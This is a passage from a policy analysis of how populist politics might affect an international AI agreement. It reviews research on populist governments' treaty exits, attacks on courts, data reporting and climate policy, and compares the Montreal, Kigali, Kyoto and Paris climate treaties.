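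Most polls on AI do not measure whether it affects how people vote. Lissner wrote in February 2026 that Americans had never voted with AI as an electoral issue, and the contests she describes in Georgia and Virginia depended largely on electricity prices. AI became more prominent during the year, and Democrats attacked Trump's resistance to regulation in the midterm campaign. Even so, neither party had much of an advantage on the issue by late September. In the AP-NORC poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026), 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. A populist from outside both parties might do well with that last group.

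### Whether anger would stop at national rules

The organisations that turn public anger into demands have mostly asked for national laws. In September 2026, while leaders at the UN discussed international cooperation, the president of the Future of Life Institute called on every country to license AI companies, make their executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt the development of AI that improves itself. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) contains no call for a treaty. Lissner expects a populist backlash and wants Democrats to answer it with regulation and help for workers, but she also wants export controls to preserve the American lead over China.

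Supporters of the populist route can reply that national rules may lead to international ones. Once a country restrains its own companies, they have a reason to want foreign competitors restrained too, and the government has a domestic system that inspectors could use. Aguirre also proposes that countries shut their markets to companies that fail basic safety requirements, which would put pressure on foreign developers without a treaty.

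But the pressure may not extend to frontier AI. A country can exclude a foreign chatbot from its market, but a Chinese laboratory that trains models for China's army doesn't need American customers. A national law could also reduce the demand for a treaty by making voters feel safer. If Congress required audits and visible harms declined, few people would march to demand inspections in Shanghai.

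### Fear of losing to China

Many of the voters who fear AI also fear that China will build it first. In a Politico poll in September 2026, 63 per cent of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether to accept falling behind to reduce the risk. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the American lead. A politician who proposed to slow only American companies would be easy for opponents to attack.

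This fear is a better argument against a unilateral pause than against a treaty. If China also kept to a treaty, the United States could slow down without falling behind, and a freeze at current levels would preserve its lead. Industry leaders have made a similar point. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. A populist could demand that the companies help bring about those conditions.

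The difficulty is that voters who distrust both their own officials and China's government would have to believe reports that China was complying. Fear of China therefore makes verification more important in domestic politics as well as between governments. But the most convincing forms of verification, such as foreign inspections of American sites, are the ones a sovereigntist would attack first.

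### Populists and technology companies

Populist leaders might also side with the industry. In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues that both see regulators, independent courts and multilateral bodies as obstacles. Weakening regulators helps technology firms expand quickly and populist leaders act without interference, even if neither likes the other. Populist leaders also increasingly depend on digital platforms to reach voters.

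Trump's record partly supports this. Technology executives helped fund his return to office, according to Lissner, and his September 2026 accord let the six companies that signed it largely police themselves. A leader who relies on an industry's money can use populist language against other targets, as Trump did when he compared people who warn about AI with climate campaigners.

However, voters do not automatically support an industry because their leader has allied with it. In AP-NORC's poll, only 31 per cent of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, and Bannon and several Republican senators have broken with him over the issue. Trump's successor as leader of the American right could decide that attacking AI companies would win more votes than taking their donations.

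The companies are also less hostile to oversight than Fortunato's argument suggests. By the time Sanders and Casar published their bill, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk were all asking for more government oversight than Trump would accept. But they did not ask for a ban, and they could still oppose a populist treaty that went beyond shared testing standards.

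## Whether populist governments leave and undermine agreements more often

If populism rules out binding agreements, populist governments should leave and undermine them more often than other governments do. Who governs should matter much less if the obstacle is rivalry and interests. Researchers have tested this by studying withdrawals from international organisations, attacks on international courts, missing data and greenhouse gas emissions. Populists do not seem to leave organisations unusually often. There is better evidence that they weaken organisations from inside and that right-wing populists pursue weaker climate policies at home.

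### Withdrawals from international organisations

The longest record of exits is in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), which draws on news reports and archives going back to 1914. It counts 387 voluntary withdrawals up to 2022, or three to four a year worldwide, and finds no recent increase. It covers only treaty-based organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings.

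Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between withdrawal from international organisations and either populism or nationalism. Many populist governments never withdraw, and many other governments have, including Canada's, which left three organisations in the early 2010s after passing an austerity budget. The states most likely to leave wanted different policies from the other members or were losing power relative to them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think a declining state has reason to force a renegotiation early, because it will have less bargaining power later.

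States were also no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement. This counts against the idea that intrusive institutions drive members out, which would be one reason to expect trouble for an AI treaty with inspectors. Other researchers have found that nationalism and an organisation's authority do affect whether states leave, so neither result is settled.

By some calculations, governments carry out about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. In 2018 Donald Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. He won lower costs for his country and dropped the threat before the withdrawal took effect. When he threatened to leave NATO, other members sped up their planned increases in military spending, and the United States stayed.

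About half of the states that withdraw from agreements later return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under Ronald Reagan and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, and a third exit is due to take effect on 31 December 2026. Even a temporary exit from an agreement on frontier AI could be very damaging, because a country that left for four years could train several generations of models before it came back.

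However, the record may be too sparse to settle the question. It contains about two withdrawals per country in more than a century. *Global Governance under Populism* (Carnegie, Clark and Zucker, 2024) uses a list of 1,482 leaders between 1900 and 2020, of whom only 51 count as populist. If each of those 51 governed for six years and withdrew from organisations at the average rate, together they would account for five or six withdrawals. At twice that rate, they would account for about eleven. A gap that small is hard to distinguish from chance. The lack of a systematic link therefore makes it unlikely that populism has a very large effect on withdrawal, but a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

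### Attacks on international courts

Populists look much more disruptive towards international courts. Between 1990 and the late 2010s, governments mounted at least 28 campaigns against the formal authority of an international court. These involved leaving the court, credibly threatening to leave, blocking its judges or proposing to cut its powers. Leaders widely regarded as populist were responsible for 18 of these campaigns, not counting doubtful cases such as Vladimir Putin.

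In several of these cases the government could have ignored the ruling. In 2008 a southern African tribunal ruled against Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe over land it had seized from a white farmer. Zimbabwe's courts would not have enforced the ruling, but Mugabe's government still campaigned against the tribunal until the region's governments abandoned it. Hugo Chávez took Venezuela out of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in 2012, although Venezuelan judges had already decided that its rulings could be unenforceable.

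Courts are an unusually good target for populists. They often protect groups a populist may already be campaigning against, such as property owners, prisoners or immigrants. A populist can also argue that unelected judges should have no say over the people's decisions. A government can often replace hostile judges at home but rarely on an international court, so leaving the court is more tempting.

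The record of attacks on courts is compatible with the withdrawal count because most international organisations, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, give populists much less to campaign against than courts do. The record of attacks also includes threats and reform proposals, while the withdrawal count includes only exits that took effect. A populist government that threatened to leave a court but stayed would therefore appear only in the first.

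Populists were responsible for 18 of the 28 attacks on courts, but that share doesn't show how often populists attack courts. Calculating that rate would also require knowing how many populist governments lost a case and accepted the ruling without attacking the court. Still, populists have never led close to two-thirds of the world's governments, so they probably do attack courts more often than other leaders.

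An AI treaty could resemble either kind of institution. A body that published technical standards would give populists few opportunities to attack it, but one that found a company in breach and ordered it to shut down a data centre would act much more like a court. The superintelligence treaty's Executive Council would have that kind of power over most members. The conditional treaty would leave enforcement to each government, which would give populists fewer foreign rulings to campaign against.

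### Staying in and obstructing

Membership records also don't show what governments do while they remain members. *Beyond Exit* (2024) distinguishes four ways to disengage from an international institution: criticism, obstruction, extortion and exit. It compares Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary, from 2010, with Trump's first administration. Both often used criticism, obstruction and extortion but rarely left.

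Populist leaders have to look radical to their supporters but also want the practical benefits of membership, so they move between tactics as it suits them. Trump criticised NATO as obsolete, and his threat to leave the postal union unless its terms improved came close to extortion. The United States has also obstructed the World Trade Organization by preventing it from appointing new appeal judges. It remained a member of all three organisations.

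*How Hostile Actors Cooperate with International Organizations* describes populist leaders who attack these organisations in speeches but cooperate with them in private. If that is common, public hostility is a poor guide to what a populist government would do about an AI agreement. But a government cannot keep its cooperation private if the agreement needs a legislature's approval.

*Beyond Exit* covers two governments, both populist, so it cannot show whether populists obstruct more than other leaders. Both cases are also now in the past. Orbán lost an election in April 2026 after sixteen years in power (Corrales and Stokes, *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, 2026). Trump returned to office in 2025 and has behaved differently than in his first term.

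The Loop's *Trump and the unmaking of multilateralism* describes Trump as an exception among right-wing populists in power. It argues that most of them avoid outright exits because leaving would make them look incompetent or irresponsible. Trump has left the World Health Organization and climate agreements, and unusually for a populist, his actions match his words. In January 2026 he announced plans to leave 66 international bodies.

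That number exaggerates the break. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that only a handful of them are on the list. Many of the other entries are forums, funds or programmes, and a few have no member states, so no state can leave them. Trump did not announce an exit from the United Nations, where the United States has a veto in the Security Council, or from the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. He seems to choose which organisations to leave based on how much influence the country would lose. If so, he would be more likely to stay in an AI agreement that gave the United States a veto, although the veto would also make obstruction easier.

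### Withholding information

International bodies depend heavily on information from their members, and a government can withhold it without announcing it. Carnegie and colleagues argue that populists withhold information for two reasons. They distrust the scientists who produce the data, so they cut budgets and dismiss experts at home, which leaves less to report. They also resent the international officials who would use the data to monitor them.

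To test this, Carnegie and colleagues took 252 World Bank indicators on health, energy and the environment from 1990 to 2018 and recorded which were missing for each country in each year. Less of the data was missing under populists (about 54 per cent) than under other leaders (about 59 per cent), because many populists have governed fairly rich countries with good statistical offices. To avoid being misled by this, the researchers mainly compared each country with itself at other times, and allowed for changes common to all countries and for differences in democracy, income and ideology.

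In that comparison, three or four more of the 252 indicators were missing when a populist was in office. That is a small share, but about as large as the difference the researchers associate with a seven-point drop on a 21-point scale of democracy. The gap appeared in figures that governments supplied directly, but there was no clear gap in figures that outsiders had estimated or in economic data. The result held when the researchers left out the United States and when they controlled for nationalism, so it is some of the best evidence that populism itself matters.

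The data that populists supplied were also less accurate. Developed countries must report their greenhouse gas emissions to the UN every year, and Carnegie and colleagues compared these reports with independent estimates. The gap between the two was about 25 per cent larger under populists. A gap that was normally 40 million tonnes, for example, would grow to about 50 million.

The errors did not consistently make emissions look lower, so most were probably not deliberate. UN experts check these reports, which makes it hard for a government to hide emissions. Carnegie and colleagues think populists damaged their countries' ability to measure emissions.

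Reporting tended to recover within about three years after a populist left office. The evidence for this recovery is weaker, because a direct comparison of the two years before and after a populist's departure had only 33 observations and its result was not statistically significant. The whole study is also observational, so something else, such as a political crisis, could both bring populists to power and disrupt a statistical office. The researchers tried to account for several such causes.

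If members of an AI agreement reported their own computing power and training runs, the reports would probably become less complete and less reliable under populist governments, whether or not anyone meant to cheat. Satellite images, chip sales records and inspectors' measurements would stay more reliable because they don't depend on governments reporting on themselves.

### Opening treaties to outside groups

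Populists may also change what a treaty contains. *Why populism may facilitate non-state actors' access to international environmental institutions* (2022) examines 88 environmental agreements from 1970 to 2011. The researchers paired each agreement with each country that negotiated and later ratified it, making 408 pairs, and scored each country's governing party for populism from 0 to 1. They then checked whether the agreement gave groups outside government, such as companies and campaign organisations, a formal right to attend its meetings.

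The estimated probability that an agreement did so rose from about 28 per cent for a government that was not populist at all to nearly 60 per cent for an extremely populist one. The proposed explanation is that populists want to weaken the officials and experts who dominate these meetings by bringing in their own allies. Under the right-wing populist Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil sent a smaller delegation than usual to the 2019 UN climate conference, but it had many members from outside government, including the national confederation of industry and the oil company Petrobras. In 2018 Syriza's government included sympathetic academics in Greece's delegation.

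These examples fit the explanation but do not establish it. A rule that admits outside groups admits Greenpeace as well as Petrobras, and a populist who wants only allies present can put them in the national delegation without changing the treaty. The main analysis also does not control for the date of each agreement. Outside groups have gained more access to international bodies over time, so if populism was also rising among the countries studied, the two could be correlated without one causing the other.

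The study covers only countries that negotiated and ratified an agreement, so it cannot show whether populists are less willing to join one. It does show that some populist governments help write environmental treaties and then accept them, which suggests that populism does not rule such agreements out. In AI diplomacy, company leaders already attend meetings with heads of government, so a populist allied with the industry could easily involve them.

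### Climate policy and emissions at home

A government can remain in a climate agreement, report its emissions honestly and still do little to cut them. In 2021 the political scientist Detlef Jahn compared emissions across 28 European Union member states. Emissions tended to rise when right-wing populists were in government in north-western and eastern Europe, and the change came quickly. They tended to fall under left-wing populist governments in southern Europe. But there were few such governments, and one of them, Syriza, ran Greece during a long economic slump, which would have held down emissions under any party.

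In *Does Populism Hinder the Green Transition?*, Balado-Naves, Llorca and Jamasb (2026) used a method that better separates cause from coincidence. They followed 230 EU regions from 1995 to 2022 and compared the change in emissions after a populist became prime minister with the change over the same period elsewhere. If, for example, emissions fell by 2 per cent in regions under a populist and by 5 per cent in the others, the method would attribute the three-percentage-point difference to populist rule.

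Their main estimate is that emissions were between 2.2 and 4.3 per cent higher under populist prime ministers. Emissions had not been on a different path before they took office, which makes it less likely that populists just won where emissions were already rising. The effect came entirely from right-wing populists, while populist prime ministers from the left and centre made no statistically significant difference.

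The size of the effect is uncertain. Balado-Naves and colleagues estimated that each additional year of populist rule raised emissions by around 9 per cent over a period of 6.4 years, using a model in which the effect can vary between places and governments can change more than once. If 9 per cent were added every year, emissions would be almost 70 per cent higher after six years, which is hard to believe. The 230 regions also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because every region in a country has the same prime minister. The strength of the evidence depends mostly on how many times a populist took or lost national office, and that number is much smaller.

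#### Policy in different political systems

*How Do Right-Wing Populist Parties Influence Climate and Renewable Energy Policies?* (Lockwood and Lockwood, 2022) looked at climate policy instead of emissions, using experts' annual ratings of 31 mostly rich countries from 2007 to 2018, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. Right-wing populist parties lowered a country's rating by about 1.2 points, or 24 per cent of the average rating of about 5.

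That estimate is for a party that held the premiership, the whole cabinet and every seat in parliament. Most right-wing populists have much less power. By the same calculation, a junior partner in a two-party coalition with 15 per cent of the seats would lower the rating by only about 5 per cent. But populists could affect policy without entering government. Their share of seats in parliament mattered at least as much as their role in the executive, perhaps because larger parties copied them to win back voters.

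The effect of right-wing populists in government depended on the electoral system and on European Union membership. In countries with strongly majoritarian elections, which usually give one party full control of the government, a cabinet made up entirely of right-wing populists lowered the rating by 58 per cent of the average. There was no significant effect in more proportional systems or inside the Union, and right-wing populists did not significantly affect renewable energy policy anywhere. The United States has majoritarian elections and is outside the Union, so it is in the group where Lockwood and Lockwood found the largest effects.

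The 58 per cent figure is based on very few governments, as Lockwood and Lockwood acknowledge. A right-wing populist led the country in only 27 of the 372 country-years they examined, and most of those were not in strongly majoritarian countries. The experts came from universities, think tanks and campaign groups, and some may have rated populists lower because of their rhetoric. The ratings also cover international policy, so withdrawing from the Paris Agreement could itself lower a country's score.

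Whether a party was on the left or the right also mattered a good deal. Lockwood and Lockwood measured every party against the non-populist right, and left-wing parties scored about 0.8 points higher. A move from the left to the non-populist right would therefore lower a country's score by about two-thirds as much as a move from the non-populist right to the populist right. Some changes of government that bring no populists to power are thus also a reason to worry about a treaty's survival.

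Right-wing populists raised emissions in the European Union but had no significant effect on climate policy there. Balado-Naves and colleagues attribute most of the rise in emissions to a short-run deterioration of institutions and a temporary increase in regional income, with little change in the energy mix. The effects on emissions and policy may have differed because EU law fixes many of the policies, while national governments still decide how strictly to enforce them. If so, binding outside rules can keep a populist government's policies formally in place without achieving their intended results. Any AI treaty would have much less power over its members than the EU has.

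### One pivotal state

Nearly all of these studies give equal weight to each country or region. Suppose twenty populist governments, including the United States, belong to an AI agreement and only the United States leaves. The populist exit rate would be 5 per cent, but the agreement would have lost the leading AI power. A low exit rate among populist governments may therefore be no guide to whether an agreement on frontier AI would survive.

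Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that one country's withdrawal rarely prompts others, but that the risk rises when the country is economically or politically powerful. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries left within five years. Sometimes the remaining members have made progress without the state that disagreed with them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that countries may have found it easier to agree on a pandemic treaty because the United States had left the World Health Organization. Easier agreement would be less useful for AI, because the absent country might be the one building the most dangerous systems.

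The United States was withdrawing from agreements long before Trump. The *ExitUS Dataset* records more than 160 cases since 1945 in which it withdrew its support from an international agreement or organisation. These cases are not confined to recent decades or to presidents who preferred to act alone. This supports the view that powerful states leave when an agreement stops suiting them, whoever governs. But some presidents may still have been more likely to leave than others, and some exits may have mattered more.

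### Treaties are not organisations

The withdrawal count is also a poor match for the agreements that matter most here, because it covers only formal organisations with at least three members. It omits the American exits from the Paris Agreement, which is not such an organisation, and it would omit an exit from an AI pact between the United States and China.

Many organisations also require little beyond dues and attendance, so a populist government can easily denounce them and stay. Its staying, as with shallow treaties, is weak evidence of how it would treat a demanding agreement.

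There is little direct evidence on whether populists join treaties in the first place. Vignoli and Onderco (2024), in *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties*, studied how quickly states ratified 350 treaties registered with the UN since 1945. States with left-wing leaders generally ratified faster than those with right-wing leaders, but the difference was clear only in democracies and only during the Cold War. Vignoli and Onderco compared left with right because the effect of populism often depends on the ideology it is combined with. Their results therefore don't show whether populists ratify treaties more slowly than other leaders with similar politics.

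### What data would settle the question

A better test would start with treaties, including bilateral and arms control agreements, and record how much each one required of its members. It would also record, for each year, whether each government negotiated, signed, ratified, complied, obstructed, threatened to leave or left. It would have to include governments that never joined. Otherwise, the data would omit populists who refused a treaty from the start, and those who remained would look unusually cooperative.

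The researchers would have to measure populism separately from nationalism and left-right ideology, preferably on a scale and from speeches made before the government decided anything about the treaty. If they classified leaders as populist partly because those leaders were hostile to international bodies, populism and exit would be linked by definition. They would also need evidence of compliance from sources other than the governments, because populist governments' own reports are less reliable.

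Close elections would offer the fairest comparison. Countries where a populist narrowly won are probably similar to those where a populist narrowly lost, so a later difference in how they treated their agreements would be easier to attribute to the populist. Researchers could then check whether the difference was larger for demanding treaties and for powerful states. Powerful states may have had too few close elections to show whether power matters, because only a handful of countries have ever been able to wreck a global agreement by leaving it.

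## What binding and voluntary climate treaties achieved

Governments have tried three designs for limiting gases that damage the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires every member to phase out particular chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets only for rich states. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each state choose its own target. American politics strongly influenced all three, mostly before Donald Trump took office in 2017.

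The table lists the Kigali Amendment of 2016 separately because it extended the Montreal Protocol from ozone-depleting chemicals to a group of greenhouse gases.

| Treaty | What it required | Penalty | Who took part | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Phase-outs of listed chemicals, with later deadlines for developing countries | Members restrict trade with outsiders | Every state | Production of CFCs for most uses ended |
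| Kigali Amendment | Cuts of 80 to 85 per cent in hydrofluorocarbons by the 2030s or 2040s | The same trade restrictions, from 2033 | Most states, including the United States and China | Production peaked in 2023 |
| Kyoto Protocol | Average cut of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels in 2008–2012, for rich states | A member that missed its target owed the shortfall plus 30 per cent | Most rich states, but not the United States; Canada left | Estimates run from no clear effect to a cut of about 7 per cent in the countries with targets |
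| Paris Agreement | A self-set target, renewed every five years, and regular reports | None | Nearly every state; the United States left twice | Lower warming projections, for several reasons |

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were standard gases in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam when scientists discovered that they destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The original Montreal Protocol only required members to halve their use of CFCs from the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. Governments tightened the schedule in 1990 and again in 1992, so that rich countries had to stop producing CFCs for most purposes by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

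An unusual rule made this easier by letting a two-thirds majority of members bring forward the deadline for a chemical the treaty already covers. The change binds every member about six months later, without a vote in any national legislature, though in practice members have always made these changes by consensus. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

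The United States Senate accepted this arrangement in 1988, when it approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0. The arrangement let foreigners change American obligations by majority vote, but only within narrow limits. The senators could see which chemicals it covered, and no foreign majority could extend it to others. Sovereigntists might otherwise have objected, as they would to the Executive Council in the proposed superintelligence treaty.

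#### Trade restrictions and the fund

The original articles, listed in the Ozone Secretariat's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), restricted trade with states outside the treaty. Members had to stop importing CFCs from those states, and later products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would therefore lose more of its export market each time another state joined.

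Restrictions like these can overcome free riding. In the earlier ten-state example, a state gets 12 by staying outside a group of four and would get 5 by joining. If lost trade reduced its payoff from staying out by more than 7, it would join.

Article 10 of the original treaty offered poorer countries only "technical assistance". In the current text, as listed by InforMEA, a UN-backed treaty database, the same article is headed "Financial mechanism". Governments created the fund in 1990, after China and India refused to join without help to pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests the money mattered, although the trade restrictions were also starting to take effect.

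#### Why the United States wanted a treaty

DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced its support for international limits in 1986. It was developing substitutes, and it knew that the United States might regulate CFCs even if other countries didn't, whereas a treaty would also bind its foreign competitors.

The United States as a whole also stood to gain from the Montreal Protocol. In 2007 the law professor Cass Sunstein compared cost-benefit estimates for the Montreal and Kyoto protocols. The Environmental Protection Agency had put the American cost of the Montreal Protocol at $21 billion and the benefits, mainly from preventing skin cancer deaths, at about $3.6 trillion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. For Kyoto, Sunstein used an estimate of $325 billion in costs to the United States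 and $12 billion in benefits.

Such estimates depend on guesses about many decades, and the one for Kyoto left out whatever a first treaty might have led to later. But no plausible correction would make Montreal a net loss for the United States. American cuts were worth making whatever other countries did, so the United States did not face the usual temptation to free ride.

#### Results

Every country has now joined the treaty, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. In 2025, the hole that opens over Antarctica each year was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the UN's weather agency, WMO (2026). At its worst, it was missing about a quarter less ozone than the average for 1990 to 2010. One good year is weak evidence of recovery, since the weather also affects the hole. The Ozone Secretariat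 attributes the shape of the 2026 hole to a strong and persistent polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the pole.

Governments might have made some of the CFC cuts without a treaty. In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that the early cuts matched what countries would have chosen in their own interest. Their argument is more persuasive for the first few years than for the complete phase-outs that followed, especially in developing countries that needed help paying for them.

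Some producers also violated the treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Independent measurements thus exposed a violation that members' own reports had missed. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities cracked down, without the treaty having to penalise China.

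### The Kigali Amendment

Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to add HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries must cut them by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut them by 80 per cent, and a few hot countries, including India, have until 2047.

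Barack Obama's administration negotiated the Kigali Amendment, but Trump's first administration never sent it to the Senate. Joe Biden's administration did, and on 21 September 2022 senators approved it by 69 votes to 27. It needed 64 votes that day, and 21 Republicans voted for it.

Many of the senators who voted for the Kigali Amendment were responding to industry. American companies such as Honeywell and Chemours owned patents on the gases that would replace HFCs, and manufacturers of air conditioners wanted to sell the same products worldwide. The manufacturers' trade association and the US Chamber of Commerce lobbied for approval, and an industry study predicted 33,000 additional manufacturing jobs. From 2033 members must restrict trade in HFCs with countries that have not joined the amendment, so American companies also risked losing export markets if the Senate refused.

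Approval added little cost at home because a law Congress passed in December 2020 already required the same 85 per cent cut by 2036. One of the law's two main sponsors was John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, where chemical companies are major employers. Trump signed it as part of a huge spending package, so his signature is weak evidence of what he thought about HFCs. By the standard that Downs and colleagues proposed, the amendment was shallow for the United States because it required little that American law did not already require.

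Senators still objected that the Montreal Protocol classes China as a developing country, which gives it later deadlines and access to the fund. Before the final vote, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a declaration that China should lose this status. John Barrasso of Wyoming called the arrangement a handout to China and voted against the amendment, but more than two-thirds of the Senate still approved it.

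Almost all members have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of plans in 91 developing countries, an average of less than $2 million each. The International Ozone Commission cites an estimate that the amendment will prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, which is a lot for one group of gases. But it notes that factories have been releasing larger amounts of HFCs and some older gases than scientists expected.

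### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol covered carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases, which nearly every part of the economy emits. It gave each rich country a target for its average emissions between 2008 and 2012. The targets for the European Union, the United States and Japan were cuts of 8, 7 and 6 per cent from 1990 levels. A country could meet part of its target by buying credits from countries that had emitted less than they were allowed, or by paying for projects that cut emissions in developing countries.

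#### The Byrd-Hagel vote

The Senate had set its terms in July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, in a resolution that passed 95-0. Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. They wanted to protect the American economy and to have developing countries accept new commitments over the same period as rich ones. The resolution had no legal force, but its supporters could easily have blocked a treaty.

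But in Berlin in 1995, the members of the UN climate convention, including the United States, had already agreed that the next treaty would contain no new commitments for developing countries. In Putnam's terms, the deals the Senate would ratify did not overlap with those developing countries would accept.

Bill Clinton's negotiators accepted a target in Kyoto anyway. The involuntary defection that followed was unusual because all the negotiators could have known in advance that the American government would be unable to deliver.

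Opposition was less uniform than the unanimous vote suggested. John Kerry, a Democrat who strongly supported action on climate change, voted for the resolution and argued that developing countries' commitments could differ from those of rich countries. In 2001 Byrd objected when others used his resolution as a reason to abandon climate negotiations. A treaty with modest obligations for China and India might therefore have won many of the 95 votes, though perhaps not the 67 it needed.

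A coalition of fossil fuel companies also helped to weaken the American commitments under Kyoto, according to research by Levy and Egan cited in *The domestic politics of international climate commitments* (Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum, 2019). George W. Bush rejected the treaty in March 2001, two months after becoming president, and gave the same two reasons the Senate had given in 1997.

#### Russia's bargaining power

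The American refusal nearly prevented the treaty from taking effect. The treaty required ratification by 55 states, including rich countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of all rich countries' carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 per cent and Russia about 17 per cent, which left only about 47 per cent among the others, so the American refusal gave Russia a veto.

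Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the treaty took effect in February 2005. The threshold was meant to ensure that the treaty had enough members to be worthwhile, but it also let a reluctant country demand major concessions in return for joining.

#### Canada's exit

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 under a Liberal government and promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level. But emissions rose under both Liberal and Conservative governments, and by the end of the decade they were more than 15 per cent above the 1990 level. In December 2011 Stephen Harper's Conservative government announced that Canada would leave the protocol. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that Canada would otherwise have to spend about C$14 billion on foreign emissions credits.

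Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a penalty of 30 per cent of the shortfall. But a member could leave on a year's notice. Canada's exit took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the target period ended, so it never faced the penalty. The targets were legally binding only on countries that remained members, and the penalty gave a country that was going to miss its target a reason to leave.

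Scholars do not usually count Harper as a populist leader, though he began his career in western Canada's populist Reform Party and called Kyoto a "socialist scheme" in 2002. His background may have made leaving Kyoto easier, but the gap between Canada's target and its emissions was already wide when he became prime minister in 2006.

#### Its effect on emissions

Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen examined the final accounts in 2016 and found that, on paper, all 36 countries that took part throughout had met their targets. Only nine had emitted more than their allowance and needed credits to comply. Together, the 36 countries emitted far less than the treaty permitted.

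Much of that success had nothing to do with climate policy. Industry in Russia, Ukraine and other formerly communist countries collapsed after 1990, so these countries' emissions were far below their targets before the treaty took effect. To measure the treaty's own effect, researchers have to estimate what each country would have emitted without it.

In 2012 the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated, from data on 40 countries between 1995 and 2007, that having a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. Countries that accepted targets may already have been planning to cut emissions, which would make the treaty look more effective than it was. To account for this, they used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries had targets, because membership tended to go with accepting a target but should not itself affect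 emissions.

But they found no reduction in countries' carbon footprints, which also count the emissions from making imported goods. Rich countries seem to have replaced some of their own production with imports from countries without targets. If so, the treaty moved emissions abroad more than it reduced them, as free-rider theory would predict when so many large producers are outside it.

Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler were more pessimistic in 2017, finding little evidence that the treaty had reduced emissions in several major emitters with targets. They compared each one with a weighted mix of places without targets whose emissions had followed a similar path before the treaty. In 2019 Nada Maamoun used a related method to estimate the treaty's effect on industrialised members as a group, and found that their emissions were about 7 per cent lower than they would have been without it.

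The two results conflict less than they appear to. A mild winter or a recession can change a single country's emissions by several per cent, so an effect of 7 per cent is hard to detect in one country but easier to detect in an average over many. The more serious doubt is about imports, since neither of these later studies rules out that emissions from making imported goods abroad offset the reductions.

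Even at its most favourable, the estimate implies a small global effect. If countries with targets produced a quarter of the world's emissions, a 7 per cent cut in their emissions would reduce the total by less than 2 per cent. The treaty's more lasting result may be the European Union's carbon market, which governments launched in 2005, largely to meet their Kyoto targets. In 2020 Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated that the market had prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2008 and 2016.

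Governments agreed on a second round of targets for 2013 to 2020, but Japan and Russia refused to take part, and the countries that accepted targets produced at most about 15 per cent of the world's emissions. States ratified the second round so slowly that it took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the day it ended.

### The Paris Agreement

The negotiators of the Paris Agreement let states set their own targets so that nearly all of them would join. The agreement is still a treaty under international law, and parts of it are legally binding. Each party must submit a target, explain it clearly, replace it every five years, pursue policies aimed at meeting it, and report on its emissions and progress. A party is not obliged to meet its target, and the committee that oversees compliance must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

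#### How the Senate shaped the text

The difficulty of getting treaties through the US Senate explains much of this design. When the Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992, its foreign relations committee stated that any later agreement with binding targets would also need the Senate's approval. After Byrd-Hagel, and with Republicans controlling the Senate in 2015, the Obama administration could not realistically expect to get 67 votes. It needed a text that the president could accept on his own authority, under the existing convention and existing American law.

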